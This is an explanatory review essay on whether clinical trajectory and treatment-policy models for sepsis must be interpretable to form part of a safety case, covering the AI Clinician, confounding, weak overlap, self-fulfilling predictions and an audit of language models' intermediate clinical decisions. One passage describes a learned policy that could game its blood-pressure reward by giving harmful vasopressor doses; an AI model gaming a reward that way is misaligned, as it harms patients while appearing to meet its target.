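# Interpretability as a safety requirement for clinical decision models

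## What trajectory models, interpretability and safety cases are

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Patients with sepsis in intensive care usually receive intravenous fluids and often vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and staff adjust both every few hours as new readings arrive. Researchers have built models that learn from old hospital records how these patients fare over time, and some also suggest the next dose. Doctors and safety engineers therefore need to decide how well people must be able to understand what a model has learned before a hospital acts on its suggestions.

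A hypothetical 68-year-old patient weighing 70 kg has pneumonia and sepsis. At 14:00 the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is 58 mmHg, below the traditional target of 65. The patient has already had about two litres of fluid. The clinicians can give more, start a vasopressor, do both or wait, and they will face the same choice again at 18:00. Prolonged low pressure damages the organs, but too much fluid can also damage them, and too much vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, write that doctors traditionally give fluids first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram, then vasopressors if the shock persists, but still debate the right balance between the two. In septic shock, when fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, more than 40% of patients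 die in hospital.

### From the record to a prediction

A trajectory model describes or predicts how one patient's condition changes over time. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, presents the process as a chain from the record, through a latent state, to a prediction.

By 14:00 the record of the patient with pneumonia contains many blood pressure readings, perhaps two lactate results (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen), and a list of drugs with their times. An encoder, typically a neural network, compresses this history into a fixed-length list of numbers called the latent state, or learned representation, usually written $z_t$. In most such networks, nobody decides what each number stands for, and training keeps whatever helps the model predict. One number might track the volume of blood in circulation,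 or several might carry that information jointly, mixed with other information. The numbers can also reflect staff habits. Nurses and doctors measure a patient more often when they are worried, so the model can learn to use the timing of a blood test alone as a sign of severity.

A second component gives $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the present state $z_t$ and the treatment $a_t$. A last component turns states back into quantities clinicians recognise, such as the blood pressure at 18:00 or the chance of dying within 90 days. Developers can simulate a day or more of the patient's course by feeding each predicted state back into the model, though small errors grow at every step.

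### Forecasts, counterfactuals and policies

People use the output of such a model to support three different claims. Here $H_t$ is everything on record up to time $t$, and $Y$ is the outcome, such as death.

- A forecast claim concerns what will happen to this patient under usual care: $p(Y \mid H_t)$.
- A counterfactual claim concerns what would happen to this patient if the clinicians gave some particular treatment $a$, whatever they would otherwise have chosen: $E[Y^{a} \mid H_t]$.
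- A policy claim concerns how patients would do on average if clinicians followed a treatment rule $\pi$: $E[Y^{\pi}]$.

A correct forecast can be bad advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has treated 100 patients with mild shock and 100 with severe shock. Doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Of the mild cases, 10% died with the drug and 15% without it. Of the severe cases, 40% died with it and 50% without. In total, 34 of the 100 patients on the drug died, compared with 22 of the 100 who went without. A model trained only on the drug and the outcome will forecast 34% mortality with the drug and 22% without. Both forecasts are correct, but a doctor who took them as advice would withhold a drug that, if severity was the only other difference between the patients, lowers mortality in both groups.

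Adding severity to the model corrects the bias in that example. Repeated decisions are harder because of treatment-confounder feedback, in which the patient's state influences the treatment and the treatment changes the patient's later state. For example, fluid given at 14:00 raises the patient's blood pressure at 18:00, which helps determine whether the patient gets a vasopressor. Adjusting for the 18:00 pressure hides part of the fluid's benefit, but leaving it out brings back the original bias. Feng and colleagues conclude that standard regression adjustment cannot handle this structure. Specialised causal methods can, on certain assumptions. One is that the record contains the reasons for clinicians' decisions, which fails whenever a doctor responds to frailty that nobody wrote down.

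Another is overlap, or support, which means that the data must include enough similar patients who received the treatment in question. Formally, this requires $P(A_t = a \mid H_t) > 0$, where $A_t$ is the treatment that the clinicians chose. If every past patient with a pressure of 58 after two litres of fluid got a vasopressor, the records contain no outcomes for such patients without one. Most models will produce an estimate anyway. Feng and colleagues want models to abstain, meaning to withhold advice when the evidence behind it is too weak.

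Policy claims matter most for treatment and are the hardest to establish from records. For example, ESICM's *SIS Perspective* (2025), a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, describes a model for vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor for patients who respond poorly to norepinephrine. The model recommended starting the drug earlier and more often than clinicians did, and this approach was associated with fewer deaths in hospital. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), a German medical news report, says that in a later randomised trial, published in JAMA, starting vasopressin earlier did not reduce mortality or any other bad outcome compared with starting it later. The trial compared early with late treatment, so it does not settle whether timing tailored to each patient would help. Its result is still a reason not to assume that a treatment rule caused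 a lower death rate seen in old records.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a sepsis dosing model from a team led at Imperial College London. Its central claim is about a policy, meaning a rule for choosing treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program works out which actions lead to the best long-run result. Such programs normally learn by trial and error, but this one learned from old records of doctors' treatment decisions and their outcomes.

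The records covered 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the same system. The team divided each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar blocks into 750 clusters, which serve as the model's states. The latent state is therefore a single label from 1 to 750 rather than a list of numbers. The program chooses among 25 dose combinations, formed from five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, with "none" as the lowest level of each.

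From the records the team counted how often each dose combination led from one state to another. Survival to 90 days earned a reward and death a penalty. The program could then compute $Q(s,a)$, the expected long-run score after giving dose combination $a$ in state $s$ and following the best rule from then on, and its advice is whichever dose combination scores highest:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

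The model would place the patient with pneumonia in one of the 750 states at 14:00 and give one of the 25 suggestions, which would apply until 18:00. The next suggestion would depend only on the patient's state at 18:00. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that ignores earlier states could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose, against usual practice.

The designers tried to protect overlap by limiting the program to doses that clinicians had chosen fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics the next year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the suggested treatment. In the other 237 states, then, at most 5% had received it.

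In the 2018 study, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the model's recommendations. The comparison used old records, and no clinician in the study had treated anyone on the basis of those recommendations. The 2019 reply describes the system as a proof of concept that is far from ready for use as a medical device.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The 2018 paper's abstract describes the AI Clinician's decisions as "clinically interpretable". "Interpretable" has two meanings that a safety argument has to distinguish.

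An interpretable model is one whose working parts a person can read and check. For example, a simple multi-state model of sepsis might have four states (stable, in shock, recovered and dead) and a rate for each move between them. An intensive care doctor can read the actual rate the model uses for the move from shock to recovery, and object if it is far too high.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The 2018 paper's evidence for interpretability was of this kind. The team trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict, from a patient's measurements, whether doctors had given a drug and whether the AI Clinician would recommend it. They then ranked the measurements by importance. Strictly, this ranking describes the forests, which are a stand-in for the AI Clinician. When critics attacked the method, Komorowski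 and colleagues defended it as a way to see which factors mattered overall, but agreed in the same 2019 reply that it does not make the advice interpretable for an individual patient. A clinician could not learn from it why a particular patient should get a particular dose.

The AI Clinician falls between the two categories. It is a table, and anyone with the code can look up any entry. But each state is an unnamed cluster in 48 dimensions, so a doctor learns very little from reading the dose listed for state 412 until somebody works out what sort of patient that state contains.

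Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose a chart beside the recommendation lists lactate as the main reason for a vasopressor. If a developer varies the lactate value across its realistic range, keeps every other input fixed, and the recommendation never changes, there is good reason to doubt the chart. A doctor may still find the chart plausible, meaning that it fits what doctors already believe, because high lactate is a good reason to worry about a septic patient. A faithful explanation doesn't make the model right, but it can show a safety reviewer where the model's reasoning is bad.

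### How a safety case fits together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes the claim that developers want a reviewer to accept, the evidence for it (test results, analyses and records of use), and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Habli and colleagues value safety cases partly because writing one makes hidden assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

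The AI Clinician is a worked example. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) first used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, meaning situations that could lead to patient harm. The hazards covered too little and too much of each treatment. For example, a patient with low blood pressure gets no vasopressor and little or no fluid, or a patient whose pressure is already high gets the maximum vasopressor dose. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made such decisions in the records and how often the model would have. The model did so less often for three of the hazards, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. After they retrained the model with a penalty for hazardous choices, it made 12% fewer of them overall than the doctors.

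In a safety case, the claim would be that the retrained model recommends dangerous doses less often than doctors give them. The evidence is that, out of 984,269 decision points, the model made 18,929 hazardous recommendations and doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The argument assumes that these four hazards are the ones that matter, and that the doctors had no good reason, missing from the data, for decisions that look like mistakes. A critic would question both assumptions. Festor and colleagues themselves call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

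A safety case must cover more than the software, because a clinician makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues describe an uncomfortable choice between clinicians working out their own answer every time, so that the system adds little, and accepting its advice blindly. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

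All the evidence in the 2022 safety study came from the model's behaviour. The researchers compared its recommendations with a list of dangerous doses, which they could do without knowing what any of the 750 states meant. One could reasonably ask whether a safety case needs interpretability at all.

### The 2026 claim

In section 7.4 of their May 2026 review, Feng and colleagues argue that interpretability does more than help people visualise a model, and call it "part of the safety case for acting on model outputs". They worry that flexible models can hide failures, such as guessing where the data are thin. In a summary later in the review, they go further and call interpretability a causal safety constraint.

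The wording has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, interpretability is one useful kind of evidence among several, and good enough behavioural tests might make up for its absence. On the strong reading, a safety case without interpretability is incomplete however well the model performs. The review does not explicitly choose between them, although the word "constraint" suggests the strong one. It is a little clearer about the kind of interpretability required, since it proposes building clinically meaningful states into the model itself, which suggests interpretable models more than explanations added after training.

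Section 7.4 offers little support for the claim. It is a four-sentence paragraph in a literature review of 119 studies, and it reports no experiment of its own. It cites two earlier publications for the claim: a 2021 article by Ahmed Allam and colleagues on analysing patient trajectories with AI, and the 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care by Omer Gottesman and colleagues. Some members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the guidelines.

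## Finding the errors that good accuracy can hide

Developers usually test a clinical model on patients whose records they kept out of training. A good result shows that the model has not just memorised its training data. But the test patients normally come from the same hospitals as the training patients, where the same doctors treated them in the same way. If the model attributes to the disease a pattern that comes from staff habits, it will still score well on both sets of records, because both contain that pattern. This error starts to matter when a hospital uses the predictions to change what its staff do.

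The most common score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts death, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Care mistaken for disease

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong in a large multi-institution project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor. Another method produced rules that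 people could read, and one of these rules assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than everyone else.

Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A doctor who trusted the prediction that they were at low risk would have sent them home without that treatment.

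Testing the model's accuracy on held-out records could not reveal this error, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care. Correcting the model would, if anything, have lowered its measured accuracy. Anyone with basic medical knowledge who read the rule could see that it was dangerous.

The project team was sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

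A developer who suspects that a model mishandles asthma can check any black box by switching the asthma entry on and off and watching the predicted risk. A readable model has the advantage for problems that nobody has thought of, which are much harder to check for.

Caruana and colleagues showed this by returning to data from the project, on 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model:

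$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers ten pairs of factors, which a reader can view as heat maps. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. A curve can show that a prediction looks medically odd but can't show why, and the researchers wanted further investigation before changing the model.

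Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana's slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), describe the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual care. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment because, although it correctly predicts outcomes under usual care, it is badly wrong about what would happen to patients with asthma under different care.

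Staff behaviour also shapes laboratory data, which can look purely biological. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict three-year survival. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival better than the result did. Whether a test was ordered at all, regardless of the result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests.

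Patients with an abnormally low white blood cell count at 4 pm survived more often (93.0%) than patients with a normal count at 4 am (85.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is sick, so the hour of the test roughly reflects how worried they were. A model that relies on the hour can score very well while giving doctors little information they did not already have.

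### Confounded treatment

A good treatment can look harmful when sicker patients get more of it, as with the vasopressor in the earlier example. Take 1,000 invented patients, 200 severe and 800 mild:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (200) | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Mild (800) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
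| All (1,000) | 240 | 68 (28.3%) | 760 | 96 (12.6%) |

A model that ignored severity would predict both overall rates correctly for new patients from the same hospital, so comparing predicted with observed deaths would not reveal a problem.

To find out what a policy would do, one has to hold the mix of patients fixed. If $l$ is severity and $a$ the treatment, then

$$E[Y^a] = \sum_l P(l)\,E[Y \mid a, l]$$

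If doctors treated everyone, mortality would be $0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 12\%$. If they treated no one, it would be $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 20\%$. The raw comparison makes treatment look 15.7 percentage points worse than no treatment, when it is 8 points better.

The calculation works only if the model still has severity to adjust for. A trajectory model compresses the patient's history into a latent state, and that state must preserve severity. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn that a developer can have every relevant factor in the record and still lose one during this compression. For instance, they write that the clinical problem determines whether predicting a patient's response to a vasopressor requires only the last dose, the total so far, or every dose with its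 time. A clinician who can inspect the states might notice one that groups mild and severe patients together.

Some confounding can't be detected by reading the model, because it comes from what the hospital never recorded or from how the researchers chose the records. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example with two resuscitation fluids. Albumin costs more than crystalloids (salt solutions), so patients who get albumin are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. A study that selects patients by billing code would therefore compare albumin patients of varying severity with the sickest crystalloid patients, making albumin look better than it is.

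Treatment-confounder feedback makes this harder. In another invented example, 100 patients are severe at 14:00. Without treatment, 80 are still severe at 18:00, and with treatment 40 are. Half of those still severe at 18:00 later die, as do 10% of those who have improved, whether or not they were treated at 14:00. The early treatment therefore cuts deaths from 42 to 26. But an analyst who compares patients of equal severity at 18:00 will find the same death rate with and without the early treatment, and conclude that it did nothing. Ignoring the 18:00 severity would bring back the confounding in the table.

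A correct analysis estimates the mix of severity each early treatment would produce at 18:00, averages later deaths over that mix, and repeats this at every later step. Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether the developers did this, because it measures predictions for patients whose treatment doctors chose.

### Weak overlap

A treatment plan can consist of common steps even though almost nobody has followed the whole plan. Suppose that at each of five steps clinicians choose the model's action with probability 0.2. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the whole plan is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, which is about six people in a database of 20,000 patients. One more death among the six would raise the plan's estimated mortality by about 17 percentage points.

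The coverage figures that the AI Clinician's designers gave for its 750 states describe only a single four-hour step. But patients in intensive care go through many such steps, and the claim about the policy concerns the whole series.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem in real records, using policies for sepsis that they had trained themselves. A standard way to estimate the value of a new policy from old records is importance sampling, which gives each patient's record a weight:

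$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the action taken at step $t$, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, the numerator is 1 when the clinician gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement anywhere in the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 kept any weight, and their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice left only 167 patients with any weight.

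With so few patients left, the estimates can be absurd. Under one version of the method, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors, because the only patients with any weight in the estimate had received neither and had been less ill to begin with. Estimating a policy's value from a simulated model of the patients was no more reliable. A value of about 50 on the researchers' scale corresponded to zero deaths, but the simulation gave the learned policy about 70.

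An accuracy score misses these gaps because it counts errors only where there are patients. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a hospital always starts dialysis above a certain creatinine level. No test patient above that level went without dialysis, so a model's predictions for such a patient can't affect its score, however wrong they are. A reader can spot the gap if the model comes with patient counts or error bars. In the pneumonia model, for example, the risk curve appeared to fall after age 100, which a reader without error bars might have taken for a real effect. The error bars there were wide and the data included very few patients over 95, so Caruana and colleagues attributed the drop to mild overfitting.

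### Informative measurement

Feng and colleagues describe a medical record as the product of three processes: the disease, the choice of treatment and the choice of what to measure. Measurement is informative when the decision to measure is itself evidence about the patient, as with the blood counts at 4 am.

The amount of data in a patient's record is itself a sign of illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Severely ill patients, in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data, as is natural when training a trajectory model, will therefore end up with a group that is sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole.

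Missing values can also cause these errors. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, because staff had either not measured it or assumed that it was normal. There were no recorded values between 40 and 120. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, presumably because doctors do not order it for people who look well. This works as long as staff keep skipping the test for the same reason. If a very sick patient misses the test because the laboratory is overloaded, the model will still lower that patient's predicted risk.

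Test accuracy cannot reveal this, because the test patients went through the same routines. Someone looking at the curve for heart rate would see an odd shape and ask about it, which is how Caruana and colleagues found the coding problem. In a latent state, the same information might be spread over dozens of unnamed numbers. Filling in missing values beforehand does not necessarily remove this information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system in which one model estimates the missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before a second model makes predictions. The developers report that the second model still has partial access to the pattern of which measurements staff took.

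### Predictions that make themselves true

The errors so far have come from the past behaviour of staff, but a model can also change how staff behave, and so change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that offers palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped most.

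In a hypothetical example, a centre treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. At six months, 40 of the fast group and 60 of the slow group are alive, and the model's accuracy score (AUC) is 0.60. The centre then stops treating the fast group, and only 20 of them survive, while the slow group stays at 60. The AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

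Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC means the change did harm. If they used to treat no one and now treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means the change did good. Real hospitals are more complicated, as van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge, but this setting is enough to show that a high AUC after deployment is not evidence of safety.

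Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, gives a better warning. The centre's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, in the same setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any treatment that affects outcomes, so a useful model must lose some calibration. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, blood pressure doesn't fall, and the predicted risk then appears too high.

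Retraining on new data can make a model's errors worse. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without getting ECMO, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient.

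Interpretability would not have helped much here. The radiotherapy model has a single input, and its predictions about fast-growing tumours are correct. The harm comes from the treatment rule the centre based on the model, and a reviewer could foresee that harm only by knowing how much each group gains from the treatment.

### Criticism of the AI Clinician's policy

The AI Clinician has several of these errors. In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues claim that the value of its chosen treatments is "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". They estimated this value from old records as the average return on a scale from –100 to +100.

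Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings in the same year. They tested their own sepsis policies rather than the AI Clinician itself, but these were very similar, with the same four-hour blocks, 25 dose combinations and, in most experiments, 750 clusters of patients. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal, were among the co-authors.

Most alarmingly, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on what happens to them without treatment, so it rated an option doctors hardly ever try as possibly better than one with known bad results. An intensive care doctor who looked at these recommendations would object immediately, but an average over all patients can hide the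 problem completely. The AI Clinician's designers excluded rarely chosen doses, which gives some protection, and a later version penalizes hazardous ones.

A second result undermines some of the main evidence for the AI Clinician, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and got the expected U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They then drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both also gave U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors all three policies were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so a large gap mostly means that the doctor gave a high dose, as doctors do for patients who are likely to die. Patients whose doses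 matched the AI Clinician's advice may therefore have died less often partly because they were less ill.

The states themselves were unstable. When the researchers grouped the patients into 100 clusters and repeated the grouping from a different random start, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. These experiments used fewer clusters than the AI Clinician, and simpler ones than a careful developer might choose. Still, a recommended dose that depends on a random number in the software can hardly reflect a settled medical fact. Developers can find this fault by running the program several times, without interpreting the model.

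Gottesman and colleagues nevertheless recommended interpretation. No statistical test can establish that a state contains every confounder, so they wanted expert clinicians to judge whether the states looked reasonable or lacked something important. They called interpretability a "fall-back" for questions that quantitative analysis cannot settle. Their position supports the weak reading of the 2026 claim better than the strong one.

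Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients. This is a natural check on a policy claim, since a policy can do well on average and still give terrible advice in a minority of cases. In reply to this critique, Komorowski and colleagues gave further details of their method.

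### Correct answers reached through unsafe steps

The AI Clinician received its only reward at the end of each stay. Similarly, tests of other clinical AI systems often give one score, for the final diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) presents ClinTraj, an audit of the decisions that language models make before the final diagnosis. The paper uses "trajectory" to mean the series of decisions that a model makes in one case.

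The audit replayed 300 cases. At each checkpoint, the system received only the evidence that doctors could have had by then, and had to decide on tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. The audit tested seven systems on the admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, and four of those seven on cases from the other two sources. An AI judge rated every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 3. To correct the judge's ratings, three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently scored every decision in a sample of 300 trajectories, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

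The table shows how many of the trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included an earlier bad decision. "Potentially unsafe" means a potential harm of 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe).

| Source | Cases | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology department, Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiology admissions at a US hospital | 96 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
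| ASCENT, teaching cases from several specialties | 108 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The samples were small and the uncertainty is wide. The 95% interval for the Chinese hospital's 55.2% runs from 42.9% to 66.9%. But the pattern held for every system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital trajectories, and 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent, and the risk was highest at the last checkpoint before discharge.

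Chen and colleagues also restarted the systems at their first error in 150 cases, with different kinds of feedback. A bare instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem and giving the right action with reasons resolved 73.6%. However, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of the cases with a full correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept applying the correction after new test results had made it out of date.

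The raters found all this without looking inside any of the systems. They read the intermediate decisions, which a hospital can do with a black box as long as it records every step. The audit is therefore a good reason to judge the whole course of a model's advice, but not in itself a reason to use interpretable models. No patient received the advice, so the audit measured only potential harm. It also did not rate the treating doctors in the same way, so it cannot show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

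Raters often disagreed about potential harm. The AI judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, about twice the physicians' 23.5%. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors for moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who quotes a rate of unsafe decisions in a safety case therefore has to state whose standard of harm it uses.

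## Deciding whether the model has to be interpretable

A hospital that accepts only interpretable models may have to turn down a more accurate one, and some of its patients could suffer for that. The requirement therefore needs an argument behind it. Feng and colleagues give none in their short paragraph on interpretability, but other parts of their review supply most of the premises:

1. When clinicians act on a model's output, they change the outcomes that the model learned to predict.
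2. A patient's record shows what happened under the treatment the patient received. It never shows what would have happened under another.
3. A model's accuracy on patients who had the usual care therefore cannot establish a claim about treating them differently.
4. Confidence in such a claim has to rest partly on assumptions about how the records came about, and on the structure of the model.
5. The people responsible for patients must be able to inspect those assumptions and that structure, so the model has to be interpretable.

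If every step held, interpretability would be indispensable, as on the strong reading of the 2026 claim.

### What the cited works support

Feng and colleagues cite two earlier works for the claim itself. In one, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues advise readers of a study of a learned treatment policy to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really rests on, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future. They discuss interpretability only in connection with the last question. For example, a program rewarded for reaching a blood pressure target may learn to give so much vasopressor that it causes long-term harm. They therefore call it "essential to interrogate" learned policies, and point to interpretable machine learning as a way to do so. They do not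 mention safety cases or say that the model itself must be readable. A developer can also interrogate an opaque policy by feeding it invented patients and looking at the doses. In their longer 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues had asked for special care in evaluating policies learned by black-box algorithms.

*Analyzing Patient Trajectories With Artificial Intelligence* (Allam, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) gives less support for requiring interpretability. Allam and colleagues value interpretability mainly as a way to learn about disease, and do not make it a condition of safe use. They favour hidden Markov models, in which a patient moves between a few unobserved states that doctors can often name. In models of alcoholism treatment, for instance, the states have corresponded to abstinence, moderate drinking and heavy drinking. Allam and colleagues call for randomised trials to find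 out whether such systems work in practice, and describe these trials as rare for trajectory models.

The citations are enough to support the weaker claim that interpretability is one useful kind of evidence, but the stronger claim that the model has to be interpretable needs the argument to support it.

### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

Clinicians who act on a model change outcomes, as the radiotherapy example showed, but how much depends on how the model is used. A forecast that helps a manager plan next week's beds alters few patients' treatment. Care also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Allam and colleagues describe a prospective study of COVID-19 patients that found some risk scores lost accuracy, partly because doctors had learned to treat the disease better.

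More data cannot supply the missing outcome, because each patient follows only one course of treatment. With 25 possible dose combinations every four hours, there are $25^5$, or nearly ten million, possible courses over 20 hours, and the patient's record contains the result of one. But researchers can estimate a drug's average effect without seeing any patient's outcome both with and without it. If a coin toss decides which patients get the drug, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, and the difference in their death rates is an estimate of the drug's effect on mortality.

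The earlier examples of confounding leave little doubt that accuracy under past care cannot establish a treatment claim. But developers can measure more than accuracy, so people do not have to rely on the model's structure instead. Feng and colleagues themselves recommend checking a model against variation in treatment that comes from outside the model. The source might be a randomised trial among patients for whom either treatment is reasonable, a natural experiment such as the introduction of a new protocol, or an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by altering treatment.

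Suppose a hospital picks half of its sepsis patients at random and reminds their doctors to consider an early vasopressor. With the reminder, 60% of patients get the drug early and 28% die. Without it, 40% get the drug early and 30% die. If the reminder affects survival only through the drug, and no doctor reacts by doing the opposite, the drug's effect on the patients whose treatment the reminder changed is

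$$\frac{0.28-0.30}{0.60-0.40} = -0.10,$$

a fall in mortality of 10 percentage points. A developer can compare that figure with the model's estimate for similar patients without knowing anything about its latent state. The calculation has assumptions of its own, for instance that the reminder does not also prompt doctors to give antibiotics sooner. But a reviewer can judge those without opening the model.

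A randomised trial of the whole system goes further, because it can support the policy claim directly, however opaque the model is. For example, a hospital could assign patients at random to care with or without the model's advice and find that fewer die with it. This counterexample makes the strong reading hard to defend.

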